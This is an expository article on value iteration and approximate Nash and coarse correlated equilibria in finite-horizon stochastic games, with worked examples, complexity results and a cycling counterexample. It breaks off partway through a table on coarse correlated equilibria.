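# Approximate equilibria in large finite-horizon multi-agent Markov decision problems: value iteration with sampling

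## Games played over several steps, and what makes them too large to solve

A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, models several players who repeatedly act at the same time in a world that changes partly by chance and partly through their actions. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) lists board games, robotics, finance, transport and cybersecurity among its current uses. Solving such a game means finding a joint way of playing from which no player would gain by deviating alone. If the game has a fixed number of steps and few states, a computer can solve it exactly by working backwards from the last step. Many games of practical interest are far too large for this. Methods for large games replace exact sums with samples and exact solutions with approximate ones, and most of the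 theory is about how much accuracy is lost as a result.

### From one player to several

With a single player, the model is a Markov decision process. At each step the player observes the current state, picks an action and collects a reward. The world then moves at random to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and the player wants the policy with the highest expected total reward.

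When the number of steps is fixed, a good policy has to depend on how many steps are left. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses a corridor of three cells in which each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the player in place. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, once. If we add an exit in the left-hand cell that gives a certain reward of 0.9 and ends the game, a player in that cell must choose between walking and exiting. With two steps left, the player can walk successfully twice, or fail once and then take the exit, so walking has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82, and the player should exit at once. With three steps left, a player who reaches the middle cell has two tries to reach the right-hand cell and succeeds with probability 0.96. Walking then has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2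 × 0.9 = 0.948, so the player should walk.

A stochastic game replaces the single action with a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, one action for each of the $n$ players, and the single reward with one reward per player. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, rewards $r_i(s,a)$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a start state $s_1$ and a horizon $H$, the number of steps in the game. The rewards and the next state depend on every player's action. A policy $\pi_i$ for player $i$ gives the probability of each of that player's actions for every state and every number of steps left.

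Everything that follows assumes that all players see the current state before they act, and that nobody sees the others' choices until everyone has chosen. This excludes poker, where some cards are hidden, and in a game with 500 vehicles it means that every driver knows where all the others are.

A policy could also depend on the whole history of play. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) note in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that a player gains nothing from this if the other players' policies ignore history, because the player always has a best reply that also ignores history and does not randomise.

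### What counts as a solution

A player's return is the sum of its rewards over the $H$ steps, so rewards of 3, 0 and 5 make a return of 8. In symbols, if all players follow the joint policy $\pi$, player $i$ expects

$$V_i^{\pi}(s_1) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_i(s_h, a_h)\right].$$

*Computation and Learning of Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Golowich, 2023) uses this convention with rewards between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and $H$. *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (Kearns, Mansour and Singh, 2013), first presented in 2000, divides the sum by the number of steps. An error of $\varepsilon$ in this average is an error of $H\varepsilon$ in the sum.

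The solution concepts are easiest to see in a game with one state and one step. In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players cooperates or defects, with these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A **best response** is an optimal policy for one player when the other players' policies are fixed. That player then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the others' random choices are part of the environment's randomness. Against a player who cooperates, defecting gives a reward of 5 and cooperating gives 3, so the best response is to defect.

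In a **Nash equilibrium**, the players randomise independently, and each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies. Here the only equilibrium is for both to defect, because defecting is also the better reply to a defector, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

**ε-Nash equilibrium.** No player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching alone:

$$V_i^{\pi_i', \pi_{-i}}(s_1) \le V_i^{\pi}(s_1) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i',$$

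where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except $i$. Mutual cooperation is a 2-Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, since a defector would raise its payoff from 3 to 5. Whether 2 is a small number depends entirely on the scale of the payoffs, which is why it matters whether a theorem speaks of sums or averages.

**Coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).** The players share a random plan that recommends an action to each of them. The plan is a CCE if no player can gain by ignoring it, when the player must decide whether to do so before seeing its recommendation. For example, a plan for rock-paper-scissors could recommend the same action to both players, choosing rock, paper or scissors with probability 1/3 each. Players who follow it always tie and earn 0. A player who ignores it and always plays one action, such as rock, faces each of the three actions equally often and also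 earns 0 on average, so the plan is a CCE. However, a player who saw the recommendation "rock" before deciding would know that the opponent was also told to play rock, and could win with paper. The plan is therefore not a correlated equilibrium, a stricter concept which requires that no player can gain by deviating after seeing its recommendation.

An approximate CCE allows a gain of at most $\varepsilon$, as above. Golowich defines a Nash equilibrium as a CCE in which the players randomise independently, so every Nash equilibrium is a CCE.

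In a game with many states, a definition of equilibrium must also specify which start states it covers. Golowich's definition considers deviations only in play that begins at the game's start state, so a policy can satisfy it and still be foolish in states that play never reaches. Kearns and colleagues make the stronger demand that the same guarantee hold from every start state.

### Opposed, mixed and shared interests

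How useful an equilibrium is depends on how the players' rewards relate to each other. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Matching pennies is a simple example. One player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and in the only equilibrium both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Kearns and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game every equilibrium gives the same payoffs, and that one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another also form an equilibrium. The players therefore don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play.

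General-sum games put no restriction on the rewards, and both facts fail. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. Each gets 2 for attending their favourite event together, 1 for attending the other event together, and 0 for going alone. Garrido-Merchán works out the three equilibria: both go to the opera, both go to football, or both randomise. When both randomise, they miss each other with probability 5/9 and each expects only 2/3. A player's expected payoff can therefore be 2, 1 or 2/3, depending on which equilibrium the players reach.

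In the third case the players share one reward. A central planner who picks the joint action then faces a Markov decision process again, but with a very large number of actions. Players who choose separately can still do badly, as another of Garrido-Merchán's examples shows. Two players each have three actions. Their shared reward is 10, 6 or 4 if both choose the first, second or third action, −20 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 0 otherwise. A planner would have both choose the first action, for a reward of 10. A player who expects its partner to choose at random calculates expected rewards of −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33 for its three actions and chooses the third, so two such players receive only 4.

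### Three ways for a game to be too large

Suppose 500 agents can each be in one of 10 conditions. A state specifies the condition of every agent, so there are $10^{500}$ states. The exact backward method stores an entry for every state at every step, and computes each entry by summing over all possible next states. Kearns and colleagues give its running time as quadratic in the number of states. Even a million states would mean $10^{12}$ pairs of state and next state for each joint action and each step.

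Joint actions multiply in the same way. Ten players with 5 actions each have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions, and an eleventh player multiplies that number by five. Even if the game has only one state, the payoff table for ten players needs an entry for each player at each joint action, or nearly 98 million numbers. Gan and Majumdar (2025), in *Value-Set Iteration*, remark that a game description listing rewards and probabilities for every joint action is already exponential in the number of players. Kearns and colleagues treat two players and say that their results extend to more, but with computational resources that grow exponentially in the number of players. They think this growth is unavoidable without special assumptions about the game.

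One way to avoid computing over every state is to build a look-ahead tree from the current one. The tree branches on every joint action and every next state that could follow, until the game ends, so it includes only states that can be reached. However, it grows exponentially with the horizon. Two players with two actions each have 4 joint actions, and if each joint action can lead to 10 next states, every node has 40 branches. The tree then has about 100 million endpoints after five steps and about $10^{16}$ after ten.

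Whether the number of states or the length of the horizon is the main obstacle depends partly on the method. The backward table grows only linearly with the horizon but becomes too large when there are many states. The size of the tree need not depend on the total number of states, but a long horizon makes it too large. Both also grow with the number of joint actions.

### Asking a simulator

Most of the work in either method goes into one kind of sum, the expected value of what follows a joint action:

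$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

With $10^{500}$ possible next states, nobody can compute this sum or even write down the probabilities. But it is often easy to draw one next state at random. If each of the 500 agents' conditions changes independently once the joint action is known, a single draw takes 500 small random choices.

A generative model, or simulator, is a program that returns a random next state on request. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 1999. For games with a fixed horizon, it defines the request as a state, an action and a step, and the model draws each next state independently. In a stochastic game, the action is a joint action. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) presents a single-player planning method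 that uses only such a model. The method was developed because the running time of traditional methods typically grows with the number of states.

Sampling works here because the accuracy of an average does not depend on how many outcomes are possible. If the values of the next states lie in a range of width $R$, the average over $m$ sampled states has a standard error of at most $R/(2\sqrt{m})$. With values between 0 and 10, 100 draws give a standard error of at most 0.5, whether there are twenty states or $10^{500}$. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. The simulator returns next states $s'$ but not their values $V(s')$, which the algorithm still has to compute.

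The definition allows queries about any state and any joint action, including states that ordinary play would almost never reach. The usual alternative is weaker. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as submitting a policy and getting back one complete run from the starting point. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "local simulator" for an intermediate option, which can return only to states it has already visited.

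Golowich's example of a combination lock shows how much a generative model can help. The lock has a row of states, each with two actions. One leads to the next state and the other to a dead end, and only the right action in the last state earns a reward. In a lock with 40 states, a player who acts at random reaches the twenty-first state about once in a million attempts ($2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$). With a generative model, the player can learn the whole combination in 80 queries, one for each state and action. The simulator removes the problem of exploration but not that of estimation. Any guarantee obtained this way is about the simulated game, and carries over to the real one only as far as the simulator is accurate.

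### Games without a last step

Much of the theory concerns games that never end, in which later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return is $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Results of this kind carry over to a fixed horizon because the rewards after step $L$ add at most $\gamma^L/(1-\gamma)$ to the return, which is small when $L$ is large.

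Suppose, then, that the players have policies for the first $L$ steps from which nobody gains more than $\varepsilon$ within those steps, and let them play anything at all afterwards. A deviating player can collect at most $\gamma^L/(1-\gamma)$ after step $L$, and what it gives up there is worth at least zero. Its total gain is therefore at most $\varepsilon + \gamma^L/(1-\gamma)$. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove this for CCE (with costs in place of rewards), and the same argument works for Nash equilibria. To bring the second term down to $\varepsilon/2$ they choose

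$$L = \left\lceil \frac{\log\big(2/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon)\big)}{\log(1/\gamma)} \right\rceil .$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this gives 51 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 757 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Daskalakis and colleagues give the shorter formula $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$, which comes to 24 and 231 steps for the same two cases. Apart from constants, the formulas differ because Daskalakis and colleagues multiply all returns by $1-\gamma$, which keeps them between −1 and 1 for any discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.1 on their scale is an error of 1 in the plain discounted sum. Without that scaling, an extra logarithm of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears. The shortened game keeps its discount weights, so its rewards shrink from step to step, and the resulting policy depends on the step. Infinite-horizon discounted games also have equilibria that don't depend on the step, but those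 are hard to compute.

A game of $H$ steps can also be converted into a discounted game that enters a permanent idle state after the last step. Yorulmaz and colleagues show that an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE of a suitable discounted version gives an approximate CCE of the original game with error $\varepsilon/\gamma^{H-1}$. At $\gamma = 1 - 1/H$, this error is below $2.72\varepsilon$. As a rough rule, $1/(1-\gamma)$ in a discounted bound corresponds to the horizon $H$.

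The rule has a limit that single-player problems don't have. Gan and Majumdar consider a game that continues only as long as both players cooperate, with $\gamma = 2/3$. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from above, cooperating forever in the endless game is worth $3/(1-2/3) = 9$ and defecting now is worth 5, so cooperation is an equilibrium. If the game is cut off after 20 steps, both players defect in the last step. In the step before, cooperating is worth at most $3 + 2/3 \times 1 \approx 3.67$, still less than 5, so both defect there as well, and so on back to the first step. The only exact equilibrium of the shortened game gives each player 1, however late the cut-off.

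This does not contradict the error bound. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the endless game, and the bound guarantees only that the short game's solutions are nearly solutions of the endless one. Cooperating throughout is a 0.0009-Nash equilibrium of the 20-step game, because the only profitable deviation is to defect in the last step, which gains 2, or about 0.0009 after discounting by $(2/3)^{19}$. Cooperation gives each player almost 9, but a method that requires an exact equilibrium at every step will never find it.

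## Solving a small game exactly, from the last step backwards

In the prisoner's dilemma that stops after 20 steps, the players work out what to do at the last step first, then at the one before it, and so on back to the start. The same reasoning solves any stochastic game with a fixed number of steps. Kearns and colleagues turned it into an algorithm called FiniteVI (for "value iteration"). It finds a Nash equilibrium of the whole game by solving one matrix game for each state and each number of steps left.

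### The algorithm

FiniteVI needs a complete description of the game, including every reward and transition probability. It also needs a Nash selection function $f$, which takes the players' payoff matrices for a one-step game and selects one of that game's Nash equilibria. Let $h$ be the number of steps left. For two players, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. At every state $s$, start from the immediate rewards. For each player $i$ and joint action $a$, set $Q_i[s,1](a) = r_i(s,a)$.
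2. Apply $f$ to the two matrices at each state. Store the action probabilities it returns as the policies $\pi_1(s,1)$ and $\pi_2(s,1)$, and store each player's expected payoff under them as $V_i[s,1]$.
3. Move one step back. At every state, build a backup matrix for each player by adding the expected value of what follows to the immediate reward:
$$Q_i[s,h](a) = r_i(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i[s',h-1].$$
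4. Apply $f$ to the backup matrices, and store the policies $\pi_i(s,h)$ and the values $V_i[s,h]$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until $h = H$, then return all the policies.

Kearns and colleagues count the last step as step 0, so their FiniteVI(T) covers $T+1$ steps of play. Their matrices hold sums of rewards, even though they define a player's return as an average. This doesn't change the equilibrium, because dividing all returns by $H$ leaves the same deviations profitable.

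### A two-step example

Consider a zero-sum game that starts in state $s$ and moves to either $x$ or $y$ for its second and last step. The row player's payoffs in the last step are

$$x:\ \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad y:\ \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the column player loses whatever the row player wins. There is no reward at $s$. If the players' choices at $s$ match (both first or both second), play moves to $x$ with probability 0.8 and to $y$ otherwise. If they differ, play moves to $y$ with probability 0.8 and to $x$ otherwise.

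FiniteVI begins with the last step. In $x$, both players mix evenly and the row player expects 1/2. In $y$, a row player who chooses the first action with probability $p$ expects $2p$ against the first column and $1-p$ against the second. These are equal at $p = 1/3$, which guarantees the row player 2/3. The column player also chooses its first action with probability 1/3, which holds the row player to 2/3.

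Now the algorithm moves back to $s$. Matching choices are worth 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.533 to the row player, and differing choices are worth 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.633. The backup matrix is therefore

$$Q_1[s,2] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.533 & 0.633 \\ 0.633 & 0.533 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The row player wants the choices to differ and the column player wants them to match, so each plays both actions with probability 1/2. The value is the average of 1/2 and 2/3, which is exactly 7/12, or about 0.583. Playing the game forwards gives the same answer. The choices match half the time, so the players reach $x$ and $y$ equally often, and 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12.

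### Why the algorithm needs whole matrices

A single-player version of the algorithm can check actions one at a time and keep only the best value so far. Kearns and colleagues point out that FiniteVI has to maintain backup matrices, not just values. It needs them because an equilibrium depends on payoffs that players would receive only if someone deviated from it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players defect in equilibrium and get 1, so neither collects the 5 for defecting against a cooperator. But if that 5 were a 2, mutual cooperation, worth 3 to each, would also be an equilibrium. A program that kept only the outcomes of equilibrium play could not distinguish the two games. It also needs both players' matrices, because the row player's payoff depends on what the column player has an incentive to do. Once $f$ has chosen an equilibrium at a state, the program can delete the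 matrices, since the next round uses only the values $V_i$.

### Why any selection function works

Kearns and colleagues prove that the policies form a Nash equilibrium from every start state, whichever selection function the program uses. They use induction on the number of steps left, showing that with $h$ steps left in any state $s$, player $i$'s expected return is exactly $V_i[s,h]$ when both players follow the policies, and player $i$ can't increase it by deviating alone.

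With one step left, this is just the definition of a Nash equilibrium, because $f$ returned an equilibrium of the matrix game at $s$.

Suppose the claim holds for $h-1$ steps. Let player 2 follow its policy while player 1 does anything it likes, including basing its choices on the history of play. Say that player 1 uses action probabilities $\alpha'$ in the first of the $h$ steps, where the algorithm had picked $\alpha$ for player 1 and $\beta$ for player 2. After a joint action $a$ and a move to state $s'$, player 1 can expect at most $V_1[s',h-1]$ from the remaining steps, by the induction hypothesis. Its total return after $a$ is therefore at most $Q_1[s,h](a)$ on average. Averaging over the first actions, player 1 expects at most

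$$Q_1[s,h](\alpha',\beta) \;\le\; Q_1[s,h](\alpha,\beta) \;=\; V_1[s,h].$$

The inequality holds because $(\alpha,\beta)$ is an equilibrium of the matrix game, and player 1 achieves the right-hand side exactly by following the policy. The same argument with the roles exchanged covers player 2, which completes the proof.

The argument holds for any equilibrium $f$ selects, as long as the values carried back belong to that equilibrium. Different selections can lead to very different play. Suppose the last step is the evening at the opera or the football, and that in an earlier step the first player, who prefers the opera, can instead cancel the evening for a payoff of 1.5 each. This player lets the evening go ahead if $f$ selects the opera, which is worth 2 to them, but cancels if $f$ selects football, which is worth only 1. Both outcomes are equilibria of the two-step game. Kearns and colleagues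 observe that a stochastic game can have exponentially many equilibria, since every state may offer such a choice.

All players must also use the same selection function. If one player's program selects the opera and the other's selects football, each player goes to its own favourite event alone and gets 0. Burkov and Chaib-draa, in *Distributed Planning in Stochastic Games with Communication* (2008), object that the selection function amounts to a central oracle that knows better than the players what is good for them. In their alternative, each player computes its own list of equilibria at every state and step, and the players then announce equilibria from their lists until they settle on one. In each round, they receive the value of an equilibrium if they all announce the same one and nothing otherwise. A player can also adopt an equilibrium that another has announced, after checking that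 nobody gains by deviating from it, which is much easier than finding an equilibrium. FiniteVI then continues with the agreed equilibrium.

### What it costs

For $n$ players with $A$ actions each and $|S|$ states, each round fills in $A^n$ entries per player at every state, and each entry is a sum over up to $|S|$ next states. The sums therefore take about

$$n \,(H-1)\, |S|^2 A^n$$

multiplications. The cost is quadratic in the number of states, linear in the number of steps and exponential in the number of players.

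With 1,000 states, 20 steps and two players who have five actions each, this comes to about 950 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in seconds. Ten players with five actions each would need about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$, roughly two million times as many. The number of states matters less if each joint action can lead to only a few of them. With ten possible next states instead of 1,000, the two-player game takes 9.5 million multiplications.

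The program must also solve one matrix game for each state at each step, or 20,000 in this example. This takes little compute in zero-sum games but can be the hardest part in general-sum games.

### When the players share one reward

If all players receive the same reward, the equilibrium step can become a maximum over joint actions:

$$V[s,h] = \max_a Q[s,h](a).$$

This is FiniteVI with a particular selection function. A joint action that gives the highest shared payoff is always a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game, since no player can do better by switching.

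Suppose both players in the example now receive what the row player received before. The best joint action gives 1 in $x$ and 2 in $y$. At $s$, matching choices are worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and differing choices are worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. The players should make different choices, and their return is 1.8.

Other selection functions give much worse equilibria. The mixed strategies from the zero-sum game are also an equilibrium of the shared game at every state, because they leave each player indifferent between its two actions. A program that selects them each time returns a Nash equilibrium with a value of 7/12, less than a third of what the players could get.

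Players who choose a joint action with the highest value may still have to break a tie. At $s$, the two joint actions in which the players differ are both worth 1.8. If each player picks one of these at random and plays its own part of it, their picks match half the time. In $x$, two joint actions again tie for best, and players who fail to coordinate there get nothing. If the players break ties separately at random, the expected return is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.25 instead of 1.8. Garrido-Merchán notes that players who act separately need a common tie-breaking rule or a shared random seed to avoid this loss.

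### Zero-sum games without a last step

FiniteVI works for any rewards, and it always stops after $H$ rounds. In a game that never ends, the natural approach is to discount future values by a factor $\gamma$ and keep repeating the backup, but whether the values and policies converge depends on the rewards.

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, showed that they do when two players have opposed interests. His model has no discount factor, but the game ends with probability at least $\rho > 0$ after every joint action. A discount factor $\gamma$ has the same effect as a constant probability $1-\gamma$ of ending, so the result also covers discounted games. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) describes the method as backward induction by players who imagine themselves at "the edge of the infinite horizon".

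The proof, which *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) presents in modern notation, relies on the fact that if no entry of a zero-sum matrix game changes by more than $\Delta$, the game's value changes by at most $\Delta$. This holds because each player can keep the strategy that was optimal before the change and be at most $\Delta$ worse off.

Suppose two guesses at the state values differ by at most $d$ at any state. The backup matrices multiply these guesses by the chance of continuing, which is at most $1-\rho$, so the matrix entries differ by at most $(1-\rho)d$, and so do the new values. Each round multiplies this bound by $1-\rho$, so the iteration converges to the same values from any starting guess. If no payoff exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the value of the game cut off after $t$ steps is within $(1-\rho)^t M/\rho$ of the value of the endless game. Solving the matrix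 games once more with the final values gives optimal stationary policies, which use the same probabilities at a state whatever the time.

Garrido-Merchán works out a case with two states and $\gamma = 0.9$. The players play matching pennies, which has value 0, in state 0 and a matrix game with value 1 in state 1. Every joint action moves them to the other state. The values must satisfy $V(0) = 0.9\,V(1)$ and $V(1) = 1 + 0.9\,V(0)$, so $V(0) \approx 4.74$ and $V(1) \approx 5.26$. Starting from zero, the iteration gives (0, 1), then (0.9, 1), then (0.9, 1.81), and after 60 rounds both values are correct to within 0.01.

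Kearns and colleagues extend the result to general-sum games, but only for security levels. A player's security level is the most it can guarantee whatever the other player does. If each round carries back security levels, the iteration converges in every discounted game, but the resulting policies needn't be an equilibrium. In the game of opera and football, each player can guarantee only 2/3, by going to its own favourite event with probability 1/3. If the second player does this, the first would expect 4/3 from going to the opera every time.

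### A general-sum game in which the iteration never settles

General-sum discounted games have stationary equilibria. Fink proved this by extending Shapley's existence result, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. But repeating the backup with a Nash selection function may never find one. Kearns and colleagues reported a counterexample where every fixed selection function fails, and in infinitely many rounds the current policies are not even an approximate equilibrium. They left the game to a longer version of their paper. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman published a counterexample small enough to run by hand in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* in 2005.

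The game has two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 3/4. Only player 1 has a choice in A, and only player 2 has a choice in B.

| State | Who chooses | Action | Next state | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Player 1 | keep | A | 1 | 0 |
| A | Player 1 | send | B | 0 | 3 |
| B | Player 2 | keep | B | 3 | 1 |
| B | Player 2 | send | A | 0 | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send. But then player 1 prefers to keep, which makes player 2 prefer to keep, and then player 1 prefers to send again.

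To follow the iteration, let $D$ be how much more player 1 expects from being in B than in A, and $E$ how much more player 2 expects from being in A than in B. Keeping gives either player an immediate reward of 1 and sending gives it 0, so player 1 sends if $\tfrac34 D > 1$, that is, if $D > 4/3$. Player 2 sends if $E > 4/3$. Starting from values of zero, the rounds go like this:

| Steps left | $D$ | $E$ | Player 1 in A | Player 2 in B |
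|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | keep | keep |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | send | keep |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | send | send |
| 4 | −2.25 | 1.5 | keep | send |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | keep | keep |
| 6 | 1.25 | −1 | keep | keep |
| 7 | 2.94 | −1.75 | send | keep |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | send | send |

The eighth round is the same as the third, so the choices repeat every five rounds forever. The repetition is exact because, whenever player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, play goes to B from both states. Only the immediate rewards then differ, so $D$ is exactly 3 and $E$ is exactly 2. A different selection function would not break the cycle. Only one player has a choice in each state, and $D$ and $E$ never equal 4/3, so every matrix game in the calculation has just one equilibrium.

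None of the policies in the cycle is close to an equilibrium if the players use it at every step. When both keep, player 1 gets 4 from A but could get 9 by sending. When player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, player 2 gets 4 from B but could get 5.14 by sending. In each of the other two pairs, one player could gain 4. So in every round, some player could gain at least 1.14 from some start state.

Shapley's argument fails because a small change in one player's values can now cause a large change in the other's. When $D$ is near 4/3, player 1 hardly cares whether it keeps or sends. In a zero-sum game, player 2 would hardly care either, but here player 2 gets 3 if player 1 sends and nothing if player 1 keeps.

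In the game's only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. Each player's probability makes the other indifferent between sending and keeping. These probabilities cannot be computed from the correct backup matrices alone. Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005), in *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games*, show this by adding the same amount $x$ to two of player 1's rewards, the reward for sending from A and the reward when player 2 keeps in B. The equilibrium backup matrices stay the same, but the equilibrium changes. With $x = 1$, player 2 must send with probability 3/4 instead of 5/12.

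Failures of this kind are fairly common. Zinkevich and colleagues generated random two-player games with a discount factor of 3/4 and ran eight variants of the iteration on them, most of which differed in the equilibrium they selected. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight settled on a stationary equilibrium. Failure is easy to notice. They note that if no value changes by more than $\varepsilon$ from one round to the next, the latest policy is an approximate correlated equilibrium with an error of at most $\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or $3\varepsilon$ at this discount factor.

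The cycling policies are still useful. Each row of the table gives the right choice for a player with that many steps left, and the policies fail only if the players use one of them forever. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that in this game, and in others like it, the players can repeat the whole cycle in order of decreasing steps left without either gaining by deviating, which they call a cyclic equilibrium. In the random games, a version of value iteration that selects the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff settled into such a cycle about 99% of the time.

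As in any discounted game, cutting this game off after enough steps gives an approximate equilibrium, provided that the program keeps the policy from every round. If the players start with the policy from round 17, which is for 17 steps left, and work back to the one from round 1, neither can gain more than about 0.09 by deviating. If they instead played the round 17 policy at every step, player 1 would always send and player 2 would always keep, and player 2 could gain 1.14 by sending.

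## Choosing which solution to compute at each state

With 1,000 states and 20 steps, FiniteVI has to solve 20,000 matrix games, and solving them can take most of the running time. The solver also determines whether the players get separate policies that each can follow alone or a shared plan that requires a common source of randomness.

### Zero-sum games

For two players with opposed interests, the standard tool is linear programming, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Software can do this in polynomial time. If $M(a,b)$ is the row player's payoff, the row player looks for action probabilities $p(a)$ and the largest number $v$ such that it expects at least $v$ against every column:

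$$\max v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a p(a)\,M(a,b) \ge v \ \text{ for every } b, \qquad \sum_a p(a) = 1, \qquad p(a) \ge 0.$$

In state $y$ of the earlier two-step example, where the payoffs are 2 and 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, the inequalities are $2p \ge v$ and $1-p \ge v$. The largest $v$ that satisfies both is 2/3, at $p = 1/3$, as before. The column player solves the mirror-image program to minimise its worst loss, and gets the same value. The two solutions together form a Nash equilibrium. If each player has five actions, the row player's program has only six unknowns.

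This works only for two players. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs, so three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard to solve as two-player general-sum games.

### Nash equilibria in general-sum games

In a general-sum game, the column player no longer wants to minimise the row player's payoff, so the program above doesn't predict what it will do. Each player's probabilities have to make the other indifferent among the actions it uses, but we don't know in advance which actions those are. Once we guess them, the remaining conditions are linear, so an algorithm can try every guess. If the players have five actions each, each can mix over 31 possible sets of actions, so there are 961 pairs of sets to try in each stage game. With 20 actions each, there are about $10^{12}$.

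There is good evidence that no method avoids this kind of growth on every game. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009, *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*) and other researchers showed that finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for a complexity class called PPAD, or "PPAD-complete". *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) summarises the results: finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players, and so is finding an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium for more players if $\varepsilon$ shrinks polynomially with the size of the game.

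PPAD is the class of search problems that a computer can quickly translate into the following problem about a huge network of one-way streets. Each junction has at most one street in and one street out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. We are given a junction where a path starts and a short program that returns the neighbours of any junction. The task is to find another junction where some path starts or ends. One must exist, because the given path has to end somewhere. But if the program labels junctions with 100 binary digits, there are about $10^{30}$ of them, and following the path could take far too long. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for them all.

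The more familiar notion of NP-hardness can't apply to a problem in which every instance has a solution, as Papadimitriou and co-authors explain in a shorter account of the result, and Nash proved that every game has an equilibrium. He used Brouwer's theorem that certain continuous maps always have a fixed point, which is a point that the map leaves where it is. Farina explains in *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)* that equilibria are therefore no harder to compute than Brouwer fixed points. PPAD-completeness means that they are also no easier, at least when an approximate fixed point is enough.

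Accepting a fixed error $\varepsilon$ makes equilibria somewhat easier to compute. An algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta tries every pair of strategies that mix evenly over a list of roughly $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ actions, repeats allowed, where $n$ is the number of actions. For fixed $\varepsilon$, it takes about $n^{\log n}$ time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proved that this running time is almost the best possible, assuming that PPAD problems take nearly exponential time. That assumption is now less secure because OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a similar claim about logical satisfiability problems, is false, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer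 science and physics*. A computer can rewrite a PPAD problem as a satisfiability problem, so a large enough speed-up for satisfiability would refute Rubinstein's assumption too. PPAD-completeness doesn't depend on either hypothesis.

### Coarse correlated equilibria

A CCE is easier to find because the unknown is a single table $q$, with one probability for each joint action, and every condition is linear in that table. The plan $q$ is a CCE of a stage game if, for every player $i$ and every fixed action $b$,

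$$\sum_a q(a)\,Q_i[s,h](a) \;\ge\; \sum_a q(a)\,Q_i[s,h](b,a_{-i}).$$

The left side is what the player expects from following the plan, and the right side is what it expects from always playing $b$ while the others follow the plan. A Nash equilibrium must also satisfy these inequalities, but it requires $q$ to be a product of separate probabilities for each player, which is not a linear constraint.

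Take the evening at the opera or the football. Let $q_{OF}$ be the probability that the plan sends the first player to the opera and the second to the football, and so on. The four conditions are:

| Player | Ignores the plan for | Condition | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
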